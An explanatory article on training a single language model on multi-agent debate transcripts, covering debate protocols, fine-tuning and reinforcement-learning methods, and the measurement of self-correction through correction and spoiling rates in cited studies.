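# Distilling multi-agent debate transcripts into a single self-critical model

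## Debate transcripts and what it means to distil them

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given a maths problem, it will usually write out some reasoning and then an answer, and a mistake anywhere in the reasoning can make the answer wrong. Multi-agent debate is one way to catch such mistakes. Several copies of a model, called agents, answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another model or group of models, the teacher. Researchers have combined the two by training a single model on recorded debates, in the hope that it will learn to find and correct its own mistakes without other agents. An early method of this kind, *MAGDi* (2024), trained one student on recorded discussions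 among several teachers.

### How a debate runs

The usual protocol comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). In the first round, each agent answers the question independently. The program that runs the debate then adds the other agents' responses to each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer, "using the solutions from other agents as additional information". Each agent writes a new response, in which it may keep or change its answer. This exchange and revision can repeat for any number of rounds. The agents tend to converge on a common answer but may still disagree, so *Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) takes a majority vote over the last round. The final answer, whether reached by agreement or by majority, is called the consensus answer.

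Du and colleagues mostly used three agents and two rounds of debate, and every agent was a copy of the same version of GPT-3.5. On a hundred arithmetic expressions, a single agent scored 67.0 percent and the debate scored 81.8 percent. On a hundred grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark, a single agent scored 77 percent and the debate 85 percent. A plain majority vote among agents scored 81 percent on the same word problems. The vote and debate scores both have margins of nearly four points, so the gap between them is only weak evidence that debate is better. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, found that debate tied with or lost to a vote when both used the same number of answers.

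The more interesting cases for training are those in which no agent starts out right. In one problem, a woman is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute. When she is 40 percent of the way through, a forced restart takes 20 minutes, and she then has to begin the download again from the start. ChatGPT first put the total time at 120 minutes, and Google's Bard put it at 100. After reading Bard's attempt, ChatGPT gave the correct answer, 160. A vote over the first answers could not have produced that number, because neither model had proposed it.

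"Debate" also has an older meaning in AI safety. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two agents take turns making short statements and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is meant to help the judge supervise answers they may be unable to check directly, since each agent has an incentive to expose flaws in the other's answer. A prompt in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) assigns each debater a statement to defend for three rounds and forbids it to concede. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) distinguish this judge-centred kind from round-robin discussion that ends in a vote, although their own critic is free to agree with the answer under review. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent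 Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) mixes the two kinds, giving debaters assigned sides and a judge but instructing them to adopt valid points and converge on the best-supported conclusion.

Cooperative debate is the natural source of training data for a model that should correct itself, because its transcripts routinely include passages in which an agent accepts a criticism and changes its answer. A debater who is not allowed to concede will write plenty of criticism but will never produce such a passage.

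### A shirt, a discount and a tax

Suppose a shirt costs 40 dollars, and the shop takes 25 percent off and then adds 10 percent tax. What does the customer pay?

Of the three agents, A and C both reason that 25 percent off and 10 percent tax come to 15 percent off, which reduces 40 dollars to 34. B takes the discount first, which leaves 30 dollars, then adds 3 dollars of tax to reach 33. In the second round, B objects that the tax applies to the discounted price, not the original. A and C then redo the sum and change their answers to 33. The debate therefore returns 33, whereas a majority vote on the first answers would have returned 34.

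The debate can also end with every agent agreeing on a wrong price. For example, B might read two responses that agree with each other, decide that the other agents must have the right method, and change its answer to 34.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 34 | 33 | 34 | 34 |
| After the exchange, if A and C revise | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| After the exchange, if B yields | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 |

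The second outcome is realistic. Du and colleagues print a debate about a concert where someone reported an audience of 48, overstating the true number by 20 percent. The true number is 40, because 40 plus 20 percent of 40 is 48. One agent got this right. The other took 20 percent off 48 and got 38.4. In the next round, the first agent called the other's solution incorrect and said it would use the right method, but then repeated the other's calculation and got 38.4. By the third round, both agents were praising each other's care with percentages and had rounded their answer to 38 people.

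Du and colleagues found their agents generally "agreeable" and suspected that earlier training on human feedback had made them so. Prompts that encouraged an agent to hold on to its own solution led to longer debates and better final answers. Later systems have used similar prompts. In *MAD-OPD* (2026), a distillation method whose teachers debate before they teach, the second-round prompt includes the sentence "You don't have to agree".

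A debate transcript records every agent's reasoning, criticism and answer in every round. A trace is one written line of reasoning that ends in an answer, and the shirt debate yields six. *Overtaught, Underlearned* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts correct traces by the agent's earlier answers. A correct trace is initial if it comes from the first round, sustained if the agent was also right in the previous round, corrected if the agent had been wrong in every earlier round, and recovered if the agent had been right, then wrong, and is now right again. When the shirt debate goes well, B produces an initial trace and a sustained one, and A and C each produce a corrected one. When B yields, the only correct trace is B's first, and the other five are wrong and support each other.

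People who want a self-critical model are drawn to the corrected solutions. In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) prioritise corrective traces, in which an agent makes an error and then repairs it after criticism. Zhou and colleagues, however, assign their labels by comparing final answers, so agent A would count as corrected whether it had worked out the tax again from the beginning or copied B's 33, even though a student model would learn very different things from the two.

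### How a model learns from a transcript

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training has set. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. In distillation, the teacher is often a larger model than the student. Luo and colleagues, for example, use a model with 32 billion parameters to teach students with as few as 0.6 billion. But a model can also learn from debates among copies of itself.

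The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which makes a model more likely to produce given example texts. Training runs through the example token by token and adjusts the weights so that each token becomes more probable given the question and everything before it. In symbols, for a question x and an example text y₁, y₂, …, y_T, training reduces the loss

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})].

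This formula doesn't depend on whether the example is correct. If the example is B's first trace, the student becomes more likely to apply the discount and then the tax. If the example is A's whole path from 34 to 33, the student becomes more likely to write the mistake as well as the correction that follows, unless the designers leave the mistaken part out of the loss.

Preference optimisation trains on pairs of responses to the same question, one marked as preferred, and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. The shirt debate supplies such pairs. B's answer of 33 can be preferred over A's first answer of 34, or A's second response over its first. This trains the model away from the wrong answer, whereas supervised fine-tuning can only imitate that answer or ignore it.

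GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, is a reinforcement-learning method, which means that the student learns from scores on its own attempts. The student writes several responses to the same question. Each response receives a reward, and GRPO compares the rewards within the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the student answers the shirt question four times, once correctly with 33 and three times incorrectly with 34, and earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four responses had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the student would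 learn nothing from the question. The version that Luo and colleagues use also keeps training stable by limiting how much a single update can gain from changing a probability and by penalizing the model for moving too far from a fixed reference copy.

The reward can come from checking the final answer, or from a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution and would ideally mark down the line where A adds the percentages together. It can also come from the debate itself. In that case, if B has yielded and the consensus answer is 34, the rewards in the example above are reversed, so the three wrong responses earn the reward and the student's one correct response receives the −1.73. Luo and colleagues guard against this by checking the consensus against the known answers to their training questions. Subramaniam and colleagues treat the final majority answer as correct,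 which lets them train on unlabelled questions but also teaches the model whatever the agents wrongly agree on.

### Why anyone would distil a debate

The obvious reason to distil a debate is to save compute. Three agents in three rounds write nine responses where a single agent writes one. If each of N agents also reads all the others, every exchange adds N × (N − 1) responses to the prompts, which is six for three agents and ninety for ten. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) describes the same growth as proportional to the number of agents times the number of shared answers. Ferreira and colleagues measured the effect over 23 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). Compared with nine independent answers from the same model, a debate of three agents over three rounds generated only about 6 percent more text, but because of the re-reading it processed 3.4 times as many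 tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long. Distillation requires the debate only once, during training, and afterwards the student uses the compute of one model to answer.

A second reason to distil, less to do with money, is that a debate doesn't change the model's weights. Agents A and C arrive at 33 because B's objection is in their prompts. When the next customer asks about a discounted, taxed pair of shoes, they start again with the same weights and may well add the percentages again. Only training can make the correction last beyond the conversation. Du and colleagues raised this possibility in their original paper, answering the complaint about cost by suggesting that debates could generate data to be "distilled back to self-improve the original base model". This is appealing because it needs no stronger teacher. Subramaniam and colleagues point out that data from the best commercial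 models are expensive, that their owners' terms often prohibit such use, and that a model trained on them cannot surpass the model that produced them.

Luo and colleagues add a third argument, that agents in a group can pass errors and biases to one another and amplify them, and that a single model avoids this. That is true when the model answers, but it can still inherit such errors from training. If B adopts an error from A and C in a transcript, a student that learns from that transcript keeps the error in its weights.

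Some methods that train on debates produce a team of models rather than a single one. Subramaniam and colleagues copy a base model into several generators, which write first answers, and several critics, which revise them. Each copy trains only on its own output from the debates, so that the copies diverge and their answers stay varied. The finished team still debates every question. *MADA-RL* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses three generators and three critics built on a model of 1.5 billion parameters, and gives a critic the strongest training signal when it is right on a question that the generators got wrong. This team averages 41.9 percent on five mathematics benchmarks, against 39.9 for untrained copies in the same roles, and writes 33,818 tokens per question. A trained generator answering alone improves very little, scoring 36.7 percent against 36.1 for the untrained model. Distillation,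 as Zhou and colleagues define it, instead produces a student that can "answer alone". Both team papers propose distillation as a way to reduce the computation needed to run their teams, but neither distils its finished team.

### What the student might gain

Suppose a student has trained on the shirt debate and a thousand others like it, and is then asked the price of a 60-dollar bag after a 20 percent discount and 5 percent tax. The right price is 50.40 dollars, but adding the percentages to get a single 15 percent discount gives 51.

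The student may write 50.40 straight away. Its first answer has then improved, but the student has not criticised anything. Perhaps the debates taught it the order of discount and tax, as a textbook would have. First-pass accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly before any review, measures this improvement.

Or it may write 51, check the solution, notice that the tax applies to 48 dollars and not to 60, and change the answer to 50.40. This is the ability to correct its own errors, which the term "self-critical model" implies. Testing for it requires measuring both how often review turns wrong answers right and how often it turns right answers wrong, because a student that had learned only to change its answers would do both. Subramaniam and colleagues addressed the second risk when training their critics by mixing debates in which an agent went from wrong to right with debates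 in which it was right from the start and kept its answer. They made the proportion adjustable.

The student may also write 51, say that it should examine this critically, remark that percentages can be tricky, and confirm 51. It has then learned only to sound like a debater, and debate transcripts contain a good deal of text that could teach this. One agent in the concert debate named the other's error and then made it in the next line, and a student trained on that trace would learn to do the same. A subtler failure is a student that knows the answer is 50.40 but writes 51 first because its examples always opened with a mistake. Its final answer would be right and its correction would look convincing, although there was no real mistake to correct.

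Most of the available numbers measure only final answers, so they can't be used to distinguish these cases. One experiment by Subramaniam and colleagues comes close to isolating the first. As a comparison for their team, they fine-tuned a single model on responses that matched the debate's majority answer and had it answer directly, without debate. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the small model Phi-3 went from 45.6 to 50.2 percent and LLaMA-3 from 46.8 to 48.8, with standard errors of about two points on every figure. Results varied much more on GSM8K, where Mistral, the weakest of the models, rose from 35.6 to 51.2 and LLaMA-3 from 75.0 to 81.6, while GPT-3.5 went from 75.6 to 75.0. On simple arithmetic, though, GPT-3.5 rose from 82.0 to 87.2. Training on the products of debate can therefore improve a single model's answers, but the size of the improvement varies widely with the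 model and the test. Subramaniam and colleagues did not test in this experiment whether any of the models became better at finding its own mistakes.

Zhou and colleagues test their students in a similar way, with one unaided answer per question and no request to check it. A student can still correct an error partway through that answer, and it then gets the same score as a student that never made the error.

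## What self-criticism is and how it is measured

To tell whether a model has corrected itself, an experimenter has to compare its answers before and after a review and read the review itself. Four abilities matter here: detecting that an answer is wrong, locating the error, explaining it, and correcting it. A model can have any one of these abilities without having the next.

### Detecting, locating, stating and repairing

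In the earlier example, a 40-dollar shirt with 25 percent off and 10 percent tax costs 33 dollars. A model might answer 34 by combining the two percentages into a single 15 percent discount. When asked whether 34 is right, it may detect an error but not locate it, saying no and then wrongly claiming that 25 minus 10 is not 15. Another model may locate the error but fail to state it, pointing to the line that combines the percentages and saying only that the step looks careless. A third may correctly state that the tax applies to the discounted price but fail to repair the answer, adding 10 percent of 40 to 30 and getting 34 again.

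A model can also repair an answer without any of the other abilities, by redoing the problem and happening to get it right. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes an example of successful self-correction that comes close to this. In the problem, Christina invites 16 friends to a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, at 2 dollars a bag, because a quarter of the guests won't come. GPT-3.5 allowed for the missing quarter twice and got 18 dollars. Its review then identified the figure of 0.75 bags per invited guest as the mistake. This criticism was false, since the problem gives that figure, but the model went on to take three quarters of 16 and reached the right answer, 24 dollars.

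Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, measured the gap between a model's ability to detect a flaw and its ability to state it. They trained models at OpenAI to summarise one aspect of a text, judge whether a summary had flaws, criticise it and revise it. In one of their examples, a model asked to describe a story's setting answers that it takes place in a medieval kingdom, and the useful criticism is that the kingdom is in a video game. A model might rate this summary as poor without being able to state that criticism.

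To measure the gap, the researchers had a model write two answers to the same question, then chose between them in two ways. The first used the model's own yes-or-no judgement of whether each answer had flaws. The second used the model's written criticisms. People rated how serious each valid criticism was, and the answer with the less serious criticism was chosen. If using the yes-or-no judgement leads to better choices, the model has information about quality that its criticisms leave out. This was the case for summaries and logic puzzles, but using the criticisms led to better choices for six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions, where a program checked the criticisms. The gap on summaries was about the same size in small and large models.

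Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge they don't articulate, but gave a reason for doubt. A model might recognise a particular human writer's style and have learned that this person's summaries are often criticised. It would then judge the summary correctly without having any specific criticism to state.

Later work also found that models are weak at writing criticism. In *CriticEval* (2024), models were better at correcting a response than at writing feedback on it. *DeepCritic* (2025) found that model critiques of individual solution steps tend to be short and superficial and often repeat the reasoning they are supposed to examine.

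Locating the error is a separate difficulty. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, But Can Correct Them*, traced poor self-correction to a failure to find mistakes, because models could correct a mistake once they were told where it was. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, asked three older models about their own wrong solutions to grade-school maths problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5 percent of its wrong solutions as wrong but repaired only 26.8 percent. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10.1 percent but repaired 29.1 percent, so it must have fixed many errors by solving the problem again. When Li gave these two models their own guesses about where the error was, they repaired about half as many. That is compatible with Tyen and colleagues' result, because a wrong guess can direct the model to the wrong line. Li writes that the guesses hurt all three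 models, but the third, DeepSeek, repaired 8 of its 30 errors with them and 5 without, a difference too small to mean much either way.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. It then reviews every answer, corrects 6 of the 30 wrong ones, and changes 7 of the 70 right ones to wrong answers. It now has 69 right, one fewer than before.

Write a for first-pass accuracy, c for the correction rate (the share of wrong first answers that become right on review) and d for the spoiling rate (the share of right first answers that become wrong). Then

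accuracy after review = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)c.

The term a(1 − d) is the fraction of answers that are right before the review and stay right, and (1 − a)c is the fraction that are wrong and get corrected. In the example, c is 6/30 = 0.2 and d is 7/70 = 0.1, so accuracy after the review is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

Review helps if this is greater than a. Subtracting a from both sides gives (1 − a)c − ad > 0, or

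c/d > a/(1 − a), which is the same as a < c/(c + d).

The model in the example corrects wrong answers at twice the rate at which it spoils right ones. Because it starts with 70 right answers for every 30 wrong ones, that ratio would have to exceed 2.33 for its accuracy to improve. The same c and d would help any model that starts below two thirds accuracy. They would raise a model from 50 percent to 55, but would lower one that starts at 95 percent to 86.5.

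*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives this formula but calls 1 − d the "confidence level" and c the "critique score". *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) uses the version for the change in accuracy. Both papers measured the rates on GSM8K and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The last column below is c/(c + d). If first-pass accuracy is above this value, review lowers it.

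| Model and test | Measured by | a (%) | c (%) | d (%) | After review (%) | Break-even a (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | Yang and colleagues | 71.0 | 44.9 | 8.3 | 78.1 | 84 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | Yang and colleagues | 93.6 | 23.9 | 3.2 | 92.1 | 88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | Zhang | 17.4 | 35.0 | 19.1 | 43.0 | 65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | Zhang | 89.3 | 35.0 | 5.4 | 88.2 | 87 |

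GPT-4 Turbo was 7.5 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, compared with 5.4 times for Llama 3 8B, the other model Yang and colleagues tested. GPT-4 Turbo still lost accuracy because it had so few wrong answers to correct. The two Llama 3.1 models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, but only the one that spoiled far fewer right answers lost accuracy.

The jump from 17.4 to 43.0 percent calls for some caution, because the newer model could probably have solved many of the "repaired" problems on its first attempt under better conditions. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the older Llama 3 8B solved 71 percent of the same problems on its first attempt. Zhang's runs did not all use the same prompts and length limits.

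The formula also shows why a higher benchmark score isn't evidence of self-correction. Suppose training raises a from 70 to 80 percent and leaves c at 0.2 and d at 0.1. The score after review rises from 69 to 76 percent, entirely because the first answers are better. Review now lowers the score by four points instead of one.

Reporting how much the score rises on review is also not enough, because the rise can be larger when first answers get worse. A student that has learned to make a mistake and then fix it would have a low a, a high c and a large gain, so all three rates are needed. Even c is hard to compare before and after training, because a better model makes different and perhaps harder errors. Li suggests that stronger models make deeper errors, having found that DeepSeek, the most accurate of the three models, repaired only 16.7 percent of its mistakes. DeepSeek made only thirty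 mistakes, so that result could be chance. Still, having both versions of a student review the same wrong answers makes it easier to compare c before and after training.

### Review with and without outside feedback

Outside feedback gives the model information it did not have when it wrote its first answer. For example, programmers can run its code against tests and show it the error messages, a calculator can check a sum, and a person or another model can object to a step. Without such feedback, the model has only the question, its own answer and an instruction to check that answer. Huang and colleagues call correction under these conditions intrinsic self-correction.

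Debate is a form of outside feedback. When agent B objects to agent A's tax calculation, A receives text that it did not write. A student distilled from that debate has to produce the objection itself, so an agent's success at revising during a debate doesn't establish that the student can revise alone. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* that systems in which different models answer and give feedback are unsuitable for testing whether a model can improve its own response. Self-criticism also can't provide the missing knowledge when a model made an error because it lacked that knowledge, as *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

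Huang and colleagues checked earlier reports that models could correct their reasoning. They prompted a model to answer, review its answer and write feedback, and then answer again using that feedback, for up to two rounds. They found that some of the earlier studies had used the true answer to decide when to stop, ending the review as soon as the model's answer was right. The table gives accuracy in percent with and without this stopping rule on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning.

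| Model and test | First answer | Stopped by the true answer | No feedback, one round | No feedback, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

Huang and colleagues objected that someone who already has the true answer has little reason to ask a model for it. In the formula, the stopping rule also sets d to zero, so accuracy after review is a + (1 − a)c, which is never less than a. Even random guessing would look like self-correction. If a model got 70 percent of a four-option test right and the experimenter replaced each wrong answer with a random choice from the other three options, about a third of the wrong answers would become right and the score would rise to about 80 percent.

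The GPT-4 results come from 200 questions per test, so its first drop on GSM8K amounts to eight questions. GPT-3.5's drop on CommonSenseQA is far too large to be noise. Huang and colleagues attribute it to wrong options that look plausible and to a review prompt that biases the model toward changing its answer. But a more neutral prompt, which said the answer might be correct or incorrect, did not solve the problem. With the neutral prompt, Llama 2 fell from 62.0 to 36.5 percent on GSM8K over two rounds, and GPT-4 Turbo fell from 91.5 to 90.0.

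Huang and colleagues also showed that a poor first prompt can make review look useful. In an earlier experiment, models had to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not clearly say that they had to use all of them. The review then pointed out the missing ones. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, the first attempt covered 81.8 percent of the concepts, and review lowered this to 75.1 percent. Kamoi and colleagues generalised the point, arguing that a test of self-correction should start from the best first answer the model can give. In their survey of work up to May 2024, they found no reliable evidence that prompting a model to criticise itself helped on general tasks, but they found that correction worked with reliable outside feedback or after fine-tuning on large amounts of data.

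More recent results are mixed. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five newer models and found that having them review their own answers without feedback raised the pooled score on every benchmark used. The gains were largest on SAT problems, where the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. These problems are hard to solve, but proposed solutions are easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 75.6 to 93.6 percent, and the published counts imply that it corrected about 74 percent of its wrong answers and made none of its right answers wrong.

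On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, the same model's accuracy rose from 11.0 to 13.5 percent. It corrected about 12 percent of its wrong answers and changed 77 percent of its right answers to wrong ones, which looks more like answering again than checking. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model on that test, gained 1.2 points while changing 27 percent of its right answers to wrong ones. Stav and colleagues did not compare review with a majority vote, so some of the improvement on other tests may also come from having a second try.

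Zhang's study of 29 open-weight models is less encouraging. Review lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on BoolQ, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and in 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference. The title of Huang and colleagues' paper is therefore too sweeping for current models, which can correct themselves without help where an answer is easy to check. On other tasks, review can still lower accuracy.

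### Tests of real self-criticism

One way to test a model is to plant a known error in a correct solution and ask the model to review it. For example, the tester might insert the line that turns the shirt's discount and tax into 15 percent off. Because the tester knows where the error is, they can score detection, location, statement and repair separately. Saunders and colleagues used planted flaws to test how well model criticisms helped people. Writers produced summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw, and readers found it 45 percent of the time with the criticisms and 27 percent without them. The weakness of planted errors is that they may differ from the ones the model makes.

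A model that finds errors in other people's work may still overlook them in its own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests this by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response. If a model reaches the right answer in 80 of 100 cases when the error is in the user's message, but in only 28 when the error is in its own response, its "blind spot" is 1 − 28/80, or 65 percent. The average across 14 models without special reasoning training was 64.5 percent. Adding the word "Wait" after the model's error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average, which suggests that the models often could have corrected the error but did not.

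Those errors were planted, and Tsui warns that the figure does not estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use. When mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected were presented to them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. The rest may include many that the models did not know how to fix.

The tester also has to include correct answers that the model should leave alone. Li checked detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution incorrect would have scored 100 percent. GPT-3.5's 81.5 percent may therefore partly reflect a tendency to find fault. A prompt can easily create this tendency. In Yang and colleagues' tests, prompting Llama 3 8B to look for errors, rather than just asking the question again, raised its average correction rate from 29.3 to 48.7 percent, but also raised its spoiling rate from 9.1 to 32.2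 percent. In Stav and colleagues' version of the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue on about 99 percent of turns and scored worse. A model that rarely changes its answers will leave correct ones alone even if it can't tell which are correct. In Zhang's GSM8K run with OLMo 3 7B, the model had 533 right answers before review and the same 533 after it, because the procedure kept the original answer almost every time.

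Finally, the tester can remove the criticism and see whether the revised answer changes. If a model writes 34, says that the tax applies to the discounted price and then writes 33, it may have used that sentence or may have just redone the sum. If it still writes 33 when asked to revise without the sentence, it did not need the criticism. Saunders and colleagues had models revise summaries with and without a written criticism. The criticism helped only when the model wrote several criticisms and used the one it rated most helpful. Letting the model write eight revisions without any criticism and keep the best worked as well, and possibly better.

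## Training a model to copy the text of debates

The most direct way to turn debates into a self-critical model is to fine-tune a model on the debate text. The supervised loss requires a single sequence of tokens, but a debate consists of several responses written in parallel. The designers therefore have to choose which responses to include, how to order them, and which ones the model should learn to write.

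### Turning several voices into one text

In the second round of the shirt debate, agents A and C both read B's objection and change 34 to 33, without seeing each other's revisions. A flattened transcript has to put one revision first. If A's comes first, it is already in the context when the student is trained on C's, and the student can predict most of C's response by repeating A's. Some of the training therefore teaches the student to repeat an earlier response, which C did not do.

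Another choice is whether to keep the speaker labels. If the text keeps "Agent A" and "Agent B", the student learns to write a script for several speakers. Without the labels, A's 34, B's objection and A's 33 read like one person who makes a mistake and notices it. That is closer to self-criticism, but it requires rewriting lines that address someone else, such as "your solution taxes the full price". It also requires leaving out some of the six responses. With all of them included, the unlabelled text would give 34, then 33, then 34 again before giving any reason to prefer one answer.

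Masking leaves parts of the text out of the loss. Each token gets a weight m, which is 1 if the student should learn to write the token and 0 if the student should only read it:

loss = −[m₁ log p(y₁ | x) + m₂ log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + m_T log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})].

A masked token adds nothing to the loss but stays in the context for the tokens after it.

Suppose a student opens with A's mistaken reasoning, which leads to 34, one time in ten and, when it does, corrects the mistake one time in five. If we treat each turn as a single choice, the unmasked loss on A's path is −log 0.1 − log 0.2, or 2.30 + 1.61. More than half of this loss arises because the student usually gets the answer right the first time, and training reduces that part by making the mistake more likely. Masking the mistake leaves only the 1.61 for the correction.

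| Training text | Part in the loss | What becomes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| B's first response | All of it | Taking off the discount before adding the tax |
| A's second response | All of it | Reaching 33, perhaps while citing an objection that isn't there |
| A's 34, B's objection, A's 33 | All of it | Making the mistake, then objecting and repairing it |
| A's 34, B's objection, A's 33 | Objection and repair | Objecting to this mistake and repairing it once someone has made it |
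| A's 34, B's objection, A's 33 | Repair only | Accepting an objection that someone else has written |

The fourth row looks best for a self-critical student, but a student trained only on that data would see only wrong first answers and could learn to object to everything. To avoid this, Subramaniam and colleagues mixed in debates where an agent was right from the start.

Copying whole transcripts makes most sense when the aim is a better debater. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 8B on debates between people and debates between copies of GPT-4, reformatted to match its own prompts. It added one instruction-following example for every two debate examples to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo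 on the arguments of human debaters, and the resulting debater ranked between the original model and Claude 2.0. Putting example transcripts in the prompt, with the speakers renamed as winner and loser, had very little effect.

A model that answers ordinary questions by writing out a whole debate transcript would also lose much of the compute that distillation saves. The discussions that *MAGDi* distilled averaged 970 tokens per question, while its student's answers averaged 217.

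### Methods that kept the answers and dropped the exchange

The early projects mostly used debate to produce better answers, then trained a model on those answers. DebateGPT (2024) trained a model on the final responses from debates. *ACC-Debate* (2024), which trains a team of models to debate, describes the aim of DebateGPT as better data for "a single model that gives single responses". Subramaniam and colleagues later used a similar method as a comparison, training a single model on responses that matched the majority answer. The benefit varied widely from model to model.

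*CoEvol* applied the idea to general instructions. Its agents debate an existing response, turn the debate into advice, edit the response and judge the result. Models trained on the edited responses beat the baselines on two tests of general answer quality. *Can LLMs Speak For Diverse People?* (2024) used debate to tune a model to write statements supporting any controversial position a user names. On the shirt question, this kind of method would train the student on a good explanation of why the answer is 33. The explanation might be better because of B's objection, but the student would never see a wrong answer, an objection or a change of mind.

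*MAGDi* tried to keep more of the debate. GPT-4, Bard and Claude 2 answered 1,000 training questions from each of five benchmarks, two in mathematics and three in science, common sense and general reasoning, and discussed each question for up to three rounds, stopping once they all agreed. *MAGDi* records each discussion as a graph whose nodes are the responses, each labeled right or wrong. An edge runs from each response to every response in the next round, because each agent has read all the previous responses. The shirt debate would have six nodes and nine edges. Most often the agents agreed immediately, which leaves a graph with three nodes, no edges and no criticism.

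The student, Mistral 7B, trains on a weighted sum of three losses. One is the ordinary next-token loss on every correct response, given only the question. This is the case in the second row of the table above, where A's revised solution appears without B's objection, so any mention of B refers to text missing from the student's input.

Another loss contrasts right and wrong reasoning. *MAGDi* averages the student's internal representation of a response and converts it to a score between −1 and 1. For a right response with score s⁺ and a wrong one with score s⁻, the loss is

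max(0, 1 − s⁺ + s⁻).

If B's correct response (33) scores 0.5 and A's wrong response (34) scores −0.1, the loss is 0.4. It reaches zero once the correct response scores at least 1 point higher than the wrong one. This trains the student to represent the two responses differently but, unlike preference optimisation, doesn't directly make it less likely to write the wrong one.

The remaining loss uses the edges. A small additional network mixes each response's representation with those of the responses connected to it, then predicts whether each response is right. Training on these predictions also updates the student's weights. After training, *MAGDi* discards the additional network, and the student answers each question in one pass.

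The table gives the average accuracy of Mistral 7B on the five benchmarks, in percent.

| What the student trained on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No distillation | 46.17 |
| Claude 2's correct responses | 49.89 |
| Bard's correct responses | 50.63 |
| GPT-4's correct responses | 52.27 |
| All three teachers' correct first answers | 53.77 |
| Their correct responses from every round | 54.81 |
| The same, plus the contrast with wrong responses | 55.47 |
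| The same, plus the graph | 56.88 |

The full method gains 10.71 points over the untrained student, but 7.60 of those points come from answers the teachers wrote before reading one another's answers. Later rounds add about one point, and *MAGDi* acknowledges that including them also increases the amount of training data. The contrast and the graph account for the other two points. Another baseline, which trained the student on the teachers' data to predict answers and reasoning separately, reached 54.76.

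*MAGDi* also tested replacing the graph with a flattened debate, feeding all the responses to the additional network as one long sequence of tokens. The average fell to 52.8, below the 55.47 the student reached with no model of the interaction. The student didn't learn to write the flattened text, so the result doesn't settle whether flattened transcripts make bad training text. It does suggest that with a thousand debates per task, a model has trouble working out from a long sequence who was answering whom.

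Another result suggests that the student did not learn to check its work very well. Taking a majority vote over ten of its own answers raised the *MAGDi* student's accuracy on GSM8K from 52.27 to 67.42 percent, while the untrained model's rose only from 44.05 to 48.44 percent. *MAGDi* attributes the larger gain to more varied answers. A student that reliably caught its own mistakes within a single answer would gain less from voting.

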